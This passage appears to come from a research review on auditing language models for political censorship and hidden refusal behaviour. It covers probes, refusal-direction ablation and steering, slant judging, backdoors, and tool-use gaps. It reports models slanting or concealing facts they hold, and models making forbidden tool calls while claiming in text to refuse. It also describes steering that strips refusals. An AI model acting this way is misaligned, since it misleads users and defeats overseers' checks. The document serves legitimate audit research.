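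Frank wrote 24 questions on subjects sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party, such as Tiananmen, Tibet and Xinjiang, and paired each with a control question on another subject. Linear probes separated the two sets perfectly at every layer tested in all nine models. They separated questions about food from questions about technology just as well. In Qwen3-8B, probes from the third layer onward also reached 100 percent accuracy after Frank randomly shuffled the labels. With so few prompts, a probe can fit any labels, so the perfect scores are not evidence that the models represent political sensitivity.

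In a stricter test, Frank trained the probe on five of the six topics and tested it on the sixth. In eight models, the average accuracy at the best layer ranged from 93.8 to 100 percent. Frank picked the best layer after seeing the results, but in most models the choice made little difference. The exceptions were GLM-4-9B and Phi-4-mini, whose averages over a band of middle and late layers were 79 and 83 percent. The test sets are also small. The paper lists two to eight prompts per topic, 24 in total, though the published accuracies fit sets twice that size. Even with the larger sets, one mistake on Xinjiang would lower accuracy on that topic by 12.5 points.

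The results on held-out topics show that the probes learned something more general than single events. But all the sensitive questions concern China's politics and the controls concern other subjects, so a probe could succeed by detecting references to China. Using uncontroversial questions about China as controls, or adding a text-only baseline, would help rule this out.

High probe accuracy also did not distinguish models that censor from models that don't. In Chinese, four models whose probes scored between 93.8 and 99 percent gave very different replies to the same sensitive questions. Human coders classified the replies as follows, placing some in more than one category.

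| Model | Accurate | Slanted toward the party's position | Evasive | Refusal | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% | 19% |

GLM-4-9B was the only model that refused, and it was by far the most accurate. Ranking the four models from fewest to most refusals would therefore put the most accurate one last. Two people coded all the replies. They agreed perfectly on refusals and well on slant (Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but only moderately on evasion (0.40). Each model gave 32 replies, apparently to 16 prompts, each answered once normally and once with an unrelated direction ablated. The percentages therefore rest on fewer independent cases than the number of replies suggests.

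Frank also presents 01.AI's Yi-1.5-9B as a model that detects sensitive topics without acting on them. Yi refused none of the political questions in English and 6.2 percent in Chinese, although probes could identify the topics. But Frank gives no slant score for Yi and leaves it out of the main results because of problems with the data. Yi rarely refuses, but by Frank's own argument about refusal counts, that is not enough to conclude that it does not censor.

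An auditor with only black-box access can also test recognition by asking the model to classify a request instead of fulfilling it. Liu and colleagues asked the four Chinese developers' models whether each of the study's political requests involved organizing other people. Three of the models never refused to classify, and they correctly labeled 95.2 percent of the requests that criticized the government without organizing anyone. The four models had refused to fulfill 42 percent of such requests in English. The classification test was in Chinese, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that the models refuse criticism even when they can tell it from organizing. The fourth model, Doubao, refused to classify 62 of 432 items, all of them about political organizing in China.

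### Political avoidance and safety refusals inside the model

If models avoid political topics through the same mechanism they use to refuse harmful requests, a refusal direction computed from harmful prompts might detect both. Frank compared a political direction, computed from the 24 pairs of questions, with a safety direction computed from 120 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. In four of the five models, the two directions were nearly orthogonal. Their cosine similarity stayed below 0.1 in absolute value, except in Yi's earliest layers, where it reached −0.14.

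GLM-4-9B was the exception, with a cosine of 0.93 at layer 6. When Frank recomputed the model's political direction from a broader set of prompts, the cosine fell to 0.16, with an interval that included zero. Yi's cosine was 0.83 with eight prompt pairs for the safety direction, but 0.06 with 120. Frank therefore recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for such comparisons, though the political directions come from only 24.

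Orthogonal directions can still interact in later layers, as Wollschläger and colleagues found for refusal. Frank suggests that this happens in Qwen3-8B, arguing that ablating the safety direction removes political censorship. The coded replies do not support that argument. Of 48 replies written with the safety direction ablated, 35 percent were still refusals, 23 percent were evasive and none was fully accurate.

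The interventions in *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) give better evidence that political refusals can be reduced separately from refusals of harmful requests. The researchers computed a direction from politically sensitive prompts and used it to steer an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model away from refusing. The refusal rate on 340 sensitive prompts about China fell from 92 to 24 percent, while the model still refused 99 of 100 harmful requests. In two 4-billion-parameter models, the same method cut political refusals to about a third, but refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 98 to 78 percent in one and from 99 to 55 percent in the other. They suggest that the larger model represents the two kinds of refusal more distinctly. The result depends on the method, though. With the other seven combinations of formula and training data they tried on the large model,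 refusals of harmful requests dropped to between 81 and 92 percent.

The judge in this study counted deflections, omissions and state-aligned answers as refusals, so the percentages cover avoidance as well as open refusal. At the best layer, projections onto the steering direction correlated at 0.835 with the judge's scores. The direction may track both silent avoidance and open refusal, but one that represented only the topic would also correlate strongly with the scores, because the researchers contrasted political questions largely with mathematics, programming and everyday conversation. The researchers also did not check whether the steered model's new answers were true.

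### What ablation brings back

For censorship, an intervention's effect on the accuracy of answers matters more than its effect on refusals. Frank ablated the political direction in four models and reports that three of them, GLM-4-9B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini, then gave accurate answers. Human coders classified 32 replies from these three models in each condition.

| Type of reply | No ablation | Political direction ablated | Safety direction ablated |
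|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Partly factual | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Evasive, following the party's position | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Confabulated | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Nearly half the replies were accurate before the intervention, and ablating the political direction added only two, a difference that chance could easily produce. Ablating the safety direction raised the number of replies that were at least partly factual from 20 to 25, while ablating the political direction raised it to 24. There was also little open refusal to remove, since the four categories cover 31 of the 32 original replies. The panel shows that these models have much of the relevant knowledge, but not that ablating the political direction makes them more likely to state it.

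In the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, ablation made the answers worse. The model stopped refusing but named the wrong events, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. Of 96 replies, 39 percent described a wrong event, 20 percent gave a wrong date, 14 percent lost the topic and only 1 percent were accurate. Frank concludes that this model's political direction is entangled with its factual knowledge.

The strength of the intervention may be a simpler explanation. Frank used the formula

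h′ = h − α(h · r)r

with α set to 2, 5, 8, 12 or 20. Ordinary ablation corresponds to α = 1. At 2, the formula reverses the activation's component along r, and at 8 it makes the component seven times as large in the opposite direction. In the earlier two-number example, where the projection was 7, α = 8 would change it to −49. Pushing an activation so far from its normal range could well damage the model's grasp of the topic, and Frank notes that the text becomes less coherent at α = 20. Ablating the safety direction produced no wrong events, but that comparison is fair only if the interventions moved the activations by similar amounts. Results at α = 1 would help to distinguish entanglement from damage.

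A follow-up test also doesn't settle whether ablation removes refusals. Some of the prompts Frank had used to choose α for Qwen3-8B were also among the test prompts, so the follow-up kept the two sets separate. It found almost no refusals after ablation, but the unmodified model had already answered all ten new test prompts, so there were no refusals to remove. At two of the six layers, the model refused one of these prompts after ablation. Results also depend on which topics are used to compute the direction. A direction computed from Tiananmen prompts eliminated refusals of such prompts in the original experiment, but one computed from eight topics reduced refusals across those topics only from 23.6 to about 18.4 percent.

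This fits the behavioral map of the same model. In *How Alignment Routes* (2026), Frank gave Qwen3-8B 120 political prompts in 15 categories. The model refused nine, including all eight about Tiananmen. Steering against the political direction steadily reduced the Tiananmen refusals to zero. Labels assigned by a language model suggest that evasive or factual replies replaced the refusals, but Frank treats these finer labels as exploratory.

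The same paper shows that a measurable effect inside a model may not change its replies. Frank looked for attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that help turn recognition of a harmful or sensitive request into a refusal. In Phi-4-mini, one head influenced several later ones, but the model still refused 32 of 33 harmful requests with that head ablated. Ablating ten heads across several layers reduced refusals to 8 of 33. An auditor who measured only the first head's internal effect would overestimate its importance for behavior.

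### Whether slanted answers have replaced refusals

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* claims that newer Qwen models have moved from refusing political questions to slanting their answers. Frank asked each model 16 pointed questions in Chinese, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the replies from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda). The average scores exclude refusals.

| Model | Released | Refusals out of 16 | Average slant score |
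|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |

The fall in refusals from 25 percent to zero represents a drop from four refusals to none. If two models had the same refusal rate, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten. Refusals also rose before they fell, which is hard to reconcile with a steady shift. Two of the answers from Qwen3.5-9B were short scripted replies that Gemini labeled as resembling refusals, so the zero depends on not counting those replies as refusals.

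Nobody checked the top slant scores against human judgment. On a related task with 96 replies, Gemini labeled 43 as evasive in the party's favor, but the human coder agreed on only 14. Most of the other 29 were partly factual or generic. The judge scored replies about comparable Western events, such as the Kent State shootings, at about 1, so it did not rate every reply as propaganda. The large gap between Chinese and Western topics is probably real, but the rise from 4.83 to 5.00 could easily come from the judge.

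Slant also had little room to increase, because human coders found the party's position in 94 percent of the Chinese replies from Qwen2.5-7B, the oldest of the four models. The data support the simpler conclusion that slanted answers were the main form of avoidance in every generation and refusals were always the minority.

A larger study of models that describe images offers some support for a change over time. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 21,708 replies from nine models, mostly about politically sensitive pictures. Two language models judged refusal and slant separately, and their labels matched the majority of three human experts on 89 percent of a 200-reply sample. Across four generations of Qwen vision-language models, slanted answers became more common while refusals declined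 overall. The newest model was also larger and had a different architecture, so training policy may not be the only cause. Prompting in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of a slanted answer, both in models from China and in those from elsewhere.

Frank and Yang and colleagues both found the slant by reading outputs. Their results are a strong reason not to treat the refusal rate as a measure of censorship, but they don't count against black-box auditing, because an auditor who scores accuracy and slant can observe everything these two comparisons rely on. Researchers who use white-box methods can also miss slant if they measure effects by counting refusals. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* pairs a test that masks the political intent of prompts with one that erases political information from the activations. Both tests count only explicit refusals, so a model that switched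 from refusing to slanting its answers would appear less censored in either.

Small samples can distort a behavioral audit more than lack of internal access does. Frank screened 46 models through their public interfaces, comparing each model's censorship rate on questions about China with its rate on matched questions about Western events. The screen began with eight prompts of each kind and then expanded to 32.

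| Model | Difference with 8 prompts | Difference with 32 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot Kimi-K2 | +88 points | +9 points |
| DeepSeek v3-0324 | +75 points | −3 points |
| MiniMax | +61 points | 0 points |
| Baidu ERNIE | −50 points | +74 points |

In the larger screen, 29 of the 38 models with usable data treated the two kinds of question about equally, with differences of at most 10 points. Only four showed differences of more than 20 points: ERNIE, Qwen3-8B, Amazon Nova and a model from Meituan. Eight models had seemed to censor Western topics more than Chinese ones in the small screen, but this pattern vanished in the larger one.

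Frank attributes the reversals to noise. With eight prompts of each kind, the difference between two rates has a standard error of up to 25 points, and with 32 it is up to 12.5. Noise could explain moderate changes, but ERNIE's result moved by 124 points, more than four times the largest combined standard error. The first eight prompts were probably unrepresentative, or technical errors affected some replies. The screen also seems to have counted more than refusals, since it found a 74-point difference for Qwen3-8B, which refused only 12.5 percent of English questions in another of the study's tests. Without a clear definition of what the screen counted, an auditor cannot tell which models in the neutral group answered without slant and which merely refused little.

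### Asking a model to check its own answers

A false or incomplete answer counts as avoidance only if the model could have done better. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, using Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and 90 questions on 12 topics censored in China. To establish the facts, they took 20 replies to each question from GPT-4.1-mini, extracted individual claims, verified them with another model and kept the more than 1,500 that appeared at least three times.

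Ten ordinary replies per question from the 8-billion-parameter model together contained 26 percent of the facts. After fine-tuning on general examples of honesty, the figure was 73 percent. Those examples had nothing to do with the censored topics, so the facts must already have been in the model. Showing the models truthful answers to unrelated questions also increased accuracy, including in much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 and a 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. That method needs only black-box access. No method removed all the false statements.

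Casademunt and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could identify the untruthful replies, using three main methods.

- **Classification.** The researchers showed the censored model its own reply as if another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate.
- **Confession.** They asked the model directly, in a follow-up question, whether its last reply had been inaccurate or biased.
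- **Activation probes.** They trained a linear probe on 306 pairs of conversations. The replies in each pair were identical, but the user had asked for accurate information in one and inaccurate information in the other.

Classification came close to the performance of uncensored GPT-4.1-mini, which the researchers treat as an upper bound. The probe did about as well as classification on the 8-billion-parameter model but worse on Qwen3-32B. It needs less compute, because it reads activations directly and the model does not have to write an assessment. Confession worked fairly well on Qwen3-32B, though with more false alarms. But the 8-billion-parameter model confessed more often after truthful replies than after untruthful ones, so the wording of the question can determine whether self-assessment works at all.

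The probe's training data did not involve Chinese politics, so its success is evidence that the activations carry information about whether a censored reply is true. But white-box access added little for detecting such replies. The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder to look for suppressed facts and found that most latents were tied to the words that activated them.

Some features of the test made the task easier. The researchers left out ambiguous replies, on which measures of honesty disagreed, and subtly slanted answers are likely to be among them. They also chose questions that the models sometimes answered correctly over questions that the models always refused. GPT-4.1-mini supplied both the reference facts and the upper bound, so a model with better knowledge might score above that bound. Classification also fails when a model refuses to do it, as Doubao did on the most sensitive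 subjects in the study by Liu and colleagues.

### Finding slanted topics without a list

All these tests start from topics that researchers already suspect. The crawler that mapped DeepSeek-R1's forbidden topics does not need a list of suspected topics, but it keeps a topic only if the model refuses it, so it would miss one that always gets a fluent, slanted answer. A black-box auditor could replace the crawler's refusal test with a check for accuracy or slant, but the judge would be less reliable.

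Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, propose a white-box alternative that needs neither labels nor a list of topics. They fine-tune a second, publicly available model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then compare the two models' activations on new prompts. If the suspect model processes a subject in an unusual way that the ordinary prompts did not reveal, the activations should differ more on that subject.

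Tests of the method covered several kinds of hidden behavior, including political censorship in Qwen2.5-7B. The method had to rank the two groups of prompts related to censored topics near the top of a fixed pool of 518 groups. It scored 0.54 using plain distances between activations and 0.30 using cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order scores 0.16. With only two relevant groups, the score depends heavily on the rank of each. A large difference could also mean that the second model knows less about Chinese politics. The auditor still has to read the suspect model's replies to find out whether it refuses, slants its answers or answers accurately on a topic that ranks high.

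## Models that refuse alike but differ inside

Two models can refuse every prompt on an auditor's list and still differ in ways that matter. A difference may be unsampled, meaning that it would appear in the replies if the auditor sent other prompts. For instance, the models that Chang and colleagues compared had the same safety training but were vulnerable to different jailbreaks. A difference may also be unobservable, meaning that the models reply identically to every possible prompt, and only someone who examines the weights or trains the models further can find it.

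### Same refusals, different training

In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built pairs of models with different training histories but nearly identical refusals. They started from Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. They trained one model in each pair to give safe replies to 1,000 prompts, and trained the other to give harmful replies to the same prompts before giving it the same safety training. They repeated this three times at each size.

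Both models in each pair then replied to 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, once each at temperature zero. At every size, neither version gave more than four harmful replies out of 960 over the three runs. The researchers next fine-tuned both models on harmful replies and repeated the test.

| Model size | Training before the safety training | Harmful replies after 200 examples | After 800 examples |
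|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | None | 18.5% | 22.9% |
| 0.5B | Harmful replies | 25.4% | 30.1% |
| 4B | None | 32.9% | 43.6% |
| 4B | Harmful replies | 44.8% | 43.4% |
| 7B | None | 43.3% | 49.5% |
| 7B | Harmful replies | 47.3% | 54.4% |

Refusals weakened faster at first in the models with earlier harmful training. The difference was clearest at 4B, where it was 12 percentage points after 200 examples, but it had disappeared by 800. At 7B it stayed between 3 and 6 points, often less than the variation between runs.

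### From an activation to a list of words

Yang, Yan and colleagues also looked for a difference in the activations before this last round of training. They used the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It builds on an older method, the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer, as if the layers in between did not exist. The logit lens works poorly when earlier layers represent a concept along a different direction from the final layer. The Jacobian lens corrects for this with a matrix J:

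readout = softmax(W · LN(Jh))

J describes how a small change to the activation h would change the final vectors at the same and later token positions, averaged over many texts. For example, suppose h is (3, 0) and the later layers on average move the first number into second place, so Jh is (0, 3). If W has the row (1, 0) for "hello" and (0, 1) for "password", the logit lens ranks "hello" first and the Jacobian lens ranks "password" first.

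The result is a ranking of the vocabulary by how strongly the activation tends to make the model write each token, now or later. The ranking is approximate because one matrix replaces many non-linear layers. The basic version also misses concepts that take more than one token to write.

Yang, Yan and colleagues fitted a separate lens to each model, using 1,000 ordinary texts. They gave the models 800 harmful prompts, 100 in each of eight categories. They read the activations at the first token of each reply and 25, 50 and 75 percent of the way through, and kept the 20 highest-ranked tokens at each position.

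The language model Qwen2.5-32B rated these tokens in two passes. In the first, it received only the prompt, the category and one token, and rated whether the token named something concrete and relevant to the harm. In the second, it assigned the token a role. The count included only concrete terms for a harmful goal or a means of achieving it, such as "phishing", and excluded terms for recognizing or preventing harm. The input never included which model, layer or reply a token came from, so the ratings could not be biased toward the expected result.

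A human annotator confirmed 107 of the 110 explicit hazard terms in a sample that the judge had rated as concrete. The annotator did not check the roles, although the count depends on them.

### A tenth of a word

The models with earlier harmful training had more hazardous words in their lists, averaged over the layers between 45 and 90 percent of the way through the network. The difference was 0.07 words per list of 20 at 0.5B, 0.11 at 4B and 0.07 at 7B. Even at 4B, that is about one extra hazardous word in every nine lists. These models had more hazardous words in 21 of the 24 combinations of model size and request category, so the difference does not come from a single kind of request.

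Its size depends heavily on the lens. The researchers compared three versions on one training run per size.

| Readout | 0.5B | 4B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens fitted to each model | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Logit lens | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| One Jacobian lens, fitted to the model before either kind of training | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

Both models share one lens in the last row, so a difference between lenses cannot explain the gap there. But the same 4B activations give a gap of 0.05 or 0.30 depending on the method, so the number has little meaning on its own. The runs in this comparison also had larger gaps than the three-run average at every size.

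The wording of the replies may explain part of the gap. Three of the four readings come from the middle of replies each model wrote itself. If a model with earlier harmful training names the hazard more often while refusing, its activations will probably yield more hazardous words, and an auditor could find that difference by reading the refusals. Taking the readings while both models processed the same refusal text would have ruled this out.

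The experiment also lacks a control for the amount of training. Unlike their counterparts, the models trained on harmful replies had an extra round of fine-tuning on the same prompts that the safety training used. A third group, trained first on harmless replies, would show whether the harmful content caused the difference.

The paper illustrates the method with examples in which a 4B model refuses a request while the lens shows a word like "phishing", and the same word appears in the model's harmful answer after retraining. These examples are weak evidence because the researchers chose them after seeing the retrained model's answers. "Phishing" appeared in 5 of the 72 lists for its prompt, and "credentials", the word in another example, appeared in only one.

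An auditor most needs to know whether the word count predicts how easily a model's refusals will weaken. The 4B models had both the largest gap in words and the largest gap after 200 harmful examples, but three model sizes are too few to establish a link. The paper describes a regression with 72 observations that would test this, but gives no result. An auditor would also usually have only one model, with no counterpart for judging whether its count is high.

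### Whether other prompts would reveal the difference

The pairs match on only 320 requests, and both models refuse almost all of them. Temperature zero can also hide large differences. In the earlier two-token example, models with refusal probabilities of 0.6 and 0.999 would both refuse every time. Repeated sampling at a higher temperature, token probabilities or a set of jailbreaks might separate the models. Without such tests, the models could still behave differently in ways the comparison didn't sample.

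Retraining already separates these models without reading activations. The 200 harmful examples amount to 50 training steps, while fitting a lens took about seven GPU-hours per model on average, so the internal method does not obviously take less compute. But retraining requires permission to fine-tune the model, which black-box access does not include.

### Differences that no prompt can reveal

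Rotating a model's weights, as described earlier, changes no output and has little practical effect. Other unobservable differences affect what a model can quickly learn. Suppose two tiny models compute

output = a × b × input

Both models have a = 0, but b is 1 in model A and 0.1 in model B. Both output 0 for every input, so no prompt can distinguish them. A researcher then trains them to output 1 when the input is 1, by minimizing (1 − ab)² with a step size of 0.1. The slope with respect to a is −2b, so a rises to 0.2 in model A and to 0.02 in model B. The slope with respect to b is zero, so b stays the same. After one step, model A outputs 0.2 and model B outputs 0.002, because model A started with a larger b.

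In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found something similar in language models with 100 million parameters. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's output probabilities on texts in both languages, until the two sets of probabilities almost matched. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster.

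A control model with random initial weights was trained to reproduce the same output probabilities. It later learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, so the bilingual model probably relearned Korean quickly because of what its weights had retained.

The experiment gives a good reason to doubt that a model has lost an ability just because its outputs no longer show it. It is not a strict case of an unobservable difference, because the outputs matched only approximately, and the retained ability was a language rather than refusal. If the DangerLens pairs also matched on jailbreaks and token probabilities, their different responses to retraining might have a similar explanation.

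*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that a backdoored classifier can differ from the original in its outputs on inputs that no one can feasibly find without a secret key, and that some backdoors are undetectable even with access to the weights.

### Refusing in chat but acting through tools

A much more common gap appears when a model can use tools. The developer describes functions to the model, such as one that retrieves a patient's record or transfers money. The model can call a function by writing its name and inputs in a structured format, and the surrounding software runs it. A map built from chat alone doesn't show whether the model would refuse to make a harmful call.

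*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) examined only the outputs of six leading models of the time, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. All six sometimes made a forbidden tool call and then declined the request in their final text. About a third of the 17,420 tests used a system prompt that told the model to check whether each action was authorized, and those tests still produced 219 such contradictions.

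Gupta, Saha and colleagues (*Behavior Beyond Text*, 2026) compared chat and tool use more directly. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in sets of three with the same underlying aim: an ordinary chat message, a version with tools, and a version with tools and added pressure to comply. Twenty fixed rules determined whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it requested protected data or left out a required approval.

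The table shows how often five open models made unsafe calls. The fourth column follows from the published rates by simple arithmetic.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls on requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls on requests not refused in chat | Unsafe calls on refused requests, with added pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 62% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% | 35% |
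| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% | 10% |

The 66 percent figure applies only to Qwen3 under pressure, and pressure did not increase unsafe calls in three of the models. A refusal in chat is somewhat informative, since every model made fewer unsafe calls on requests it had refused there. For Qwen3, though, the rate fell only from 62 to 52 percent. A low rate of unsafe calls can also mean that a model rarely uses tools. Command R made a call on only 11 percent of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

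The versions also differed in wording, because only the tool prompts included the names of particular tools. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* by keeping the text of each request fixed and changing only the instructions and tools around it. They tested eight open models on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for models with tools.

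All eight models refused less often when instructed to use the tools than in plain chat, with drops ranging from 16 percentage points in Gemma 4 12B to 84 in Llama 3.1 8B. A system prompt that described the model as an autonomous assistant but provided no tools had little consistent effect. Making the tools visible while still asking for an answer in prose lowered refusals by 6 to 39 points, so the presence of tools alone accounts for part of the drop.

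Scoring may also account for part of the difference, because a judge labeled the chat replies, while the researchers checked whether the model had called the harmful function in the tool conditions. The largest drop would probably be smaller on longer tasks. Llama 3.1 8B refused 7.5 percent of a larger set of requests in a single exchange but 32 percent when it could work over several turns. The two rates were much closer for the other models.

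These gaps are unsampled differences, since an auditor can find them by offering tools and recording the calls, but an auditor who sees only the final text may miss them. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open models a tool for fetching web pages. In 34 percent of the turns where a model fetched a page for a harmful request, it also wrote a refusal. Fetching a page does less harm than sending money, but a judge that read only the text would have recorded each of these turns as a refusal.

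### What changes in the activations

Gupta and colleagues computed a direction in each of five models from its activations on harmful and harmless chat prompts. In four of the models, harmful requests had lower projections onto this direction when tools were available, while Llama showed no clear change. Lower projections predicted unsafe tool calls in all five models, with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.86.

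The direction did not control refusal in every model, even though its readings look like a refusal signal that tools weaken. Ablating it reduced chat refusals in Command R, Mistral and Llama, but increased them from 78 to 94 percent in Qwen3. In Gemma, ablating a corrected version increased them from 66 to 100 percent. The researchers had chosen each layer by how far apart the average activations were, without testing which layer's direction best controlled refusal. A lower reading in Qwen3 or Gemma is therefore hard to interpret as a weaker tendency to refuse.

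To test whether the drop caused the unsafe calls, they reset each activation's component along the direction to its value on the matching chat prompt. This stopped 13 to 34 percent of the unsafe calls in four models and 90 percent in Gemma, which had made few before the reset. When the reset stopped an unsafe call, the model usually made no call instead of a safe one. Of the calls the models still made, 80 to 96 percent were unsafe. The direction therefore affects whether a model makes a call more than whether that call is safe.

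Rodríguez and colleagues propose instead that a model still represents the harm but needs a stronger signal before it refuses. A harm direction computed from chat prompts separated harmful from benign requests with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.91 when tools were available. At similar readings along a harm direction, the models refused much less often with tools than in chat. The gap was largest, at 43 to 98 percentage points, for the third of harmful requests with the lowest readings.

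They also found that tools shifted the activations along the harm direction no more than along a typical random direction. Gupta and colleagues tested random directions in their ablations but did not report a similar comparison for the drop in readings. The drop they found may therefore be part of a general shift in the activations when tools appear, not one specific to refusal.

The two kinds of refusal still share some causes. Nawal and colleagues steered their seven models along a refusal direction computed from ordinary text replies, and tool use changed in four of them. Tool use fell by 71 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo 12B but rose by 12 in Qwen2.5 7B, compared with steering along a random direction. The comparison was uninformative for the other three models because their tool use was already at or near its minimum or maximum under random steering.

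Training a model to refuse harmful requests in text can also reduce its tool use on such requests. Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned each of seven models on 80 written refusals and 80 harmless exchanges, none of which involved a tool. In three models, tool calls on harmful requests fell by 20 to 62 percentage points, while the models still used the tool for at least 95 percent of harmless requests. The other four lost some or all of their normal tool use or produced garbled calls. Each result comes from a single training run, so it is unclear how reliably the method would work even in the three successful models.

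## When an audit needs access to the weights

An auditor can find most hidden differences between models by sending more prompts or recording tool calls, and only a few require access to the weights. Researchers have nonetheless argued since 2024 about how much access an audit should have.

### Insufficient, or the necessary minimum

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues that auditors who can only query a model will miss too much. There are so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter, and a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Black-box auditors also can't test a model separately from the filters around it. With the weights, they could search for failures directly using gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. They could also disturb the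 activations, or fine-tune the model to look for dormant abilities.

Gradients help less with language models than with image models because tokens, unlike pixels, cannot be changed slightly. According to the paper, some black-box searches are competitive on language models.

The paper also claims that internal evidence can help rule a behavior out. For example, an auditor might want to know whether a model refuses conservative users more often than liberal ones. Comparing replies can turn up examples of this but can't rule it out. If no classifier could recover the user's politics from the activations, however, the refusals could hardly depend on them. But if a classifier does recover them, the model may still ignore them, just as Frank's probes detected sensitive topics both in models that slanted their answers and in one that mostly answered accurately. A failed probe is also only weak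 evidence that the information is absent, since another kind of classifier might find it.

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that any meaningful audit needs at least black-box access. They compare it with access to the training data, the training procedure or the untrained architecture. None of these determines how a particular model behaves, because the same data and procedure can produce models that behave differently. Chang and colleagues found such differences in refusal, where even pretraining reruns with the same data and random seed produced models vulnerable to different jailbreaks.

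According to Cen and Alur, black-box tests reveal few trade secrets, work before a model's release, and apply unchanged to models with different architectures, so a regulator can use one test for all of them. Black-box tests can also cover the version that users get. For example, an auditor who examined only the original weights of Perplexity's DeepSeek-R1 model would have missed the refusals in its compressed public version.

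Cen and Alur concede that black-box audits can't reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. They recommend adding log-probabilities or other information when a question requires it. The two papers are compatible on the main point, since a form of access can be both necessary and insufficient. They differ on how much access auditors should have by default, because Cen and Alur consider full access to the development process often unnecessary, while the other paper recommends more access whenever an audit is meant to be more rigorous.

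Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test to decide how much evidence is enough. Suppose a rule allows a model to refuse at most 5 percent of lawful requests about elections, and an auditor sends 300 randomly chosen requests and collects one reply to each. If the auditor presumes that the model complies and accepts a 5 percent risk of wrongly failing it, the model fails with 22 or more refusals. If the auditor presumes a violation and accepts a 5 percent risk of wrongly passing the model, it passes only with 8 or fewer. Between 9 and 21 refusals, the verdict depends on who bears the burden of proof. The simplest way to narrow that range is to send more requests, which doesn't require access to the weights.

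### A limit on what internal evidence can add

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, ask how much better an auditor can predict a model's behavior with an internal tool than without one. Suppose the auditor wants to predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the model will refuse a new prompt. The auditor already has a record of prompts and replies, and perhaps the model's own explanation of its behavior. If the tool's output carries I nats of further information about the outcome, then

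gain in the best achievable accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries ln 2 (about 0.69) nats when both answers are equally likely. If a tool provides 0.02 nats of information beyond what the auditor already knows, the gain is at most √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

The bound follows in three steps. First, the tool can raise the best accuracy by at most the average amount it shifts the auditor's probability of a refusal. Second, Pinsker's inequality limits each shift to √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities after and before the tool's output. Third, the average of these square roots is at most the square root of the average, and the average KL divergence is I.

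The gain can come very close to the limit. Suppose the record leaves the auditor with a 50 percent probability of refusal, and the tool moves it to 60 or 40 percent, equally often. The auditor's accuracy rises from 50 to 60 percent, a gain of 10 points. The tool's output carries 0.0201 nats of information, for which the bound is 10.03 points.

In other cases the tool provides more information but doesn't improve the auditor's accuracy. Suppose the record gives a 90 percent probability of refusal, and the tool moves it to 80 or 100 percent, equally often. The output provides 0.075 nats of information, so the bound allows accuracy to rise by up to 19 points. But the auditor predicts a refusal either way and is right 90 percent of the time with or without the tool. The tool would still help an auditor who needed accurate probabilities.

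The value of I depends on what the auditor already knows. Each new reply can reduce what a tool adds, and I would be zero if the auditor had a complete record of a fixed model's behavior. The bound also describes an ideal auditor, whereas a real one can misread a tool and do worse than without it.

### Hidden rules in 720 models

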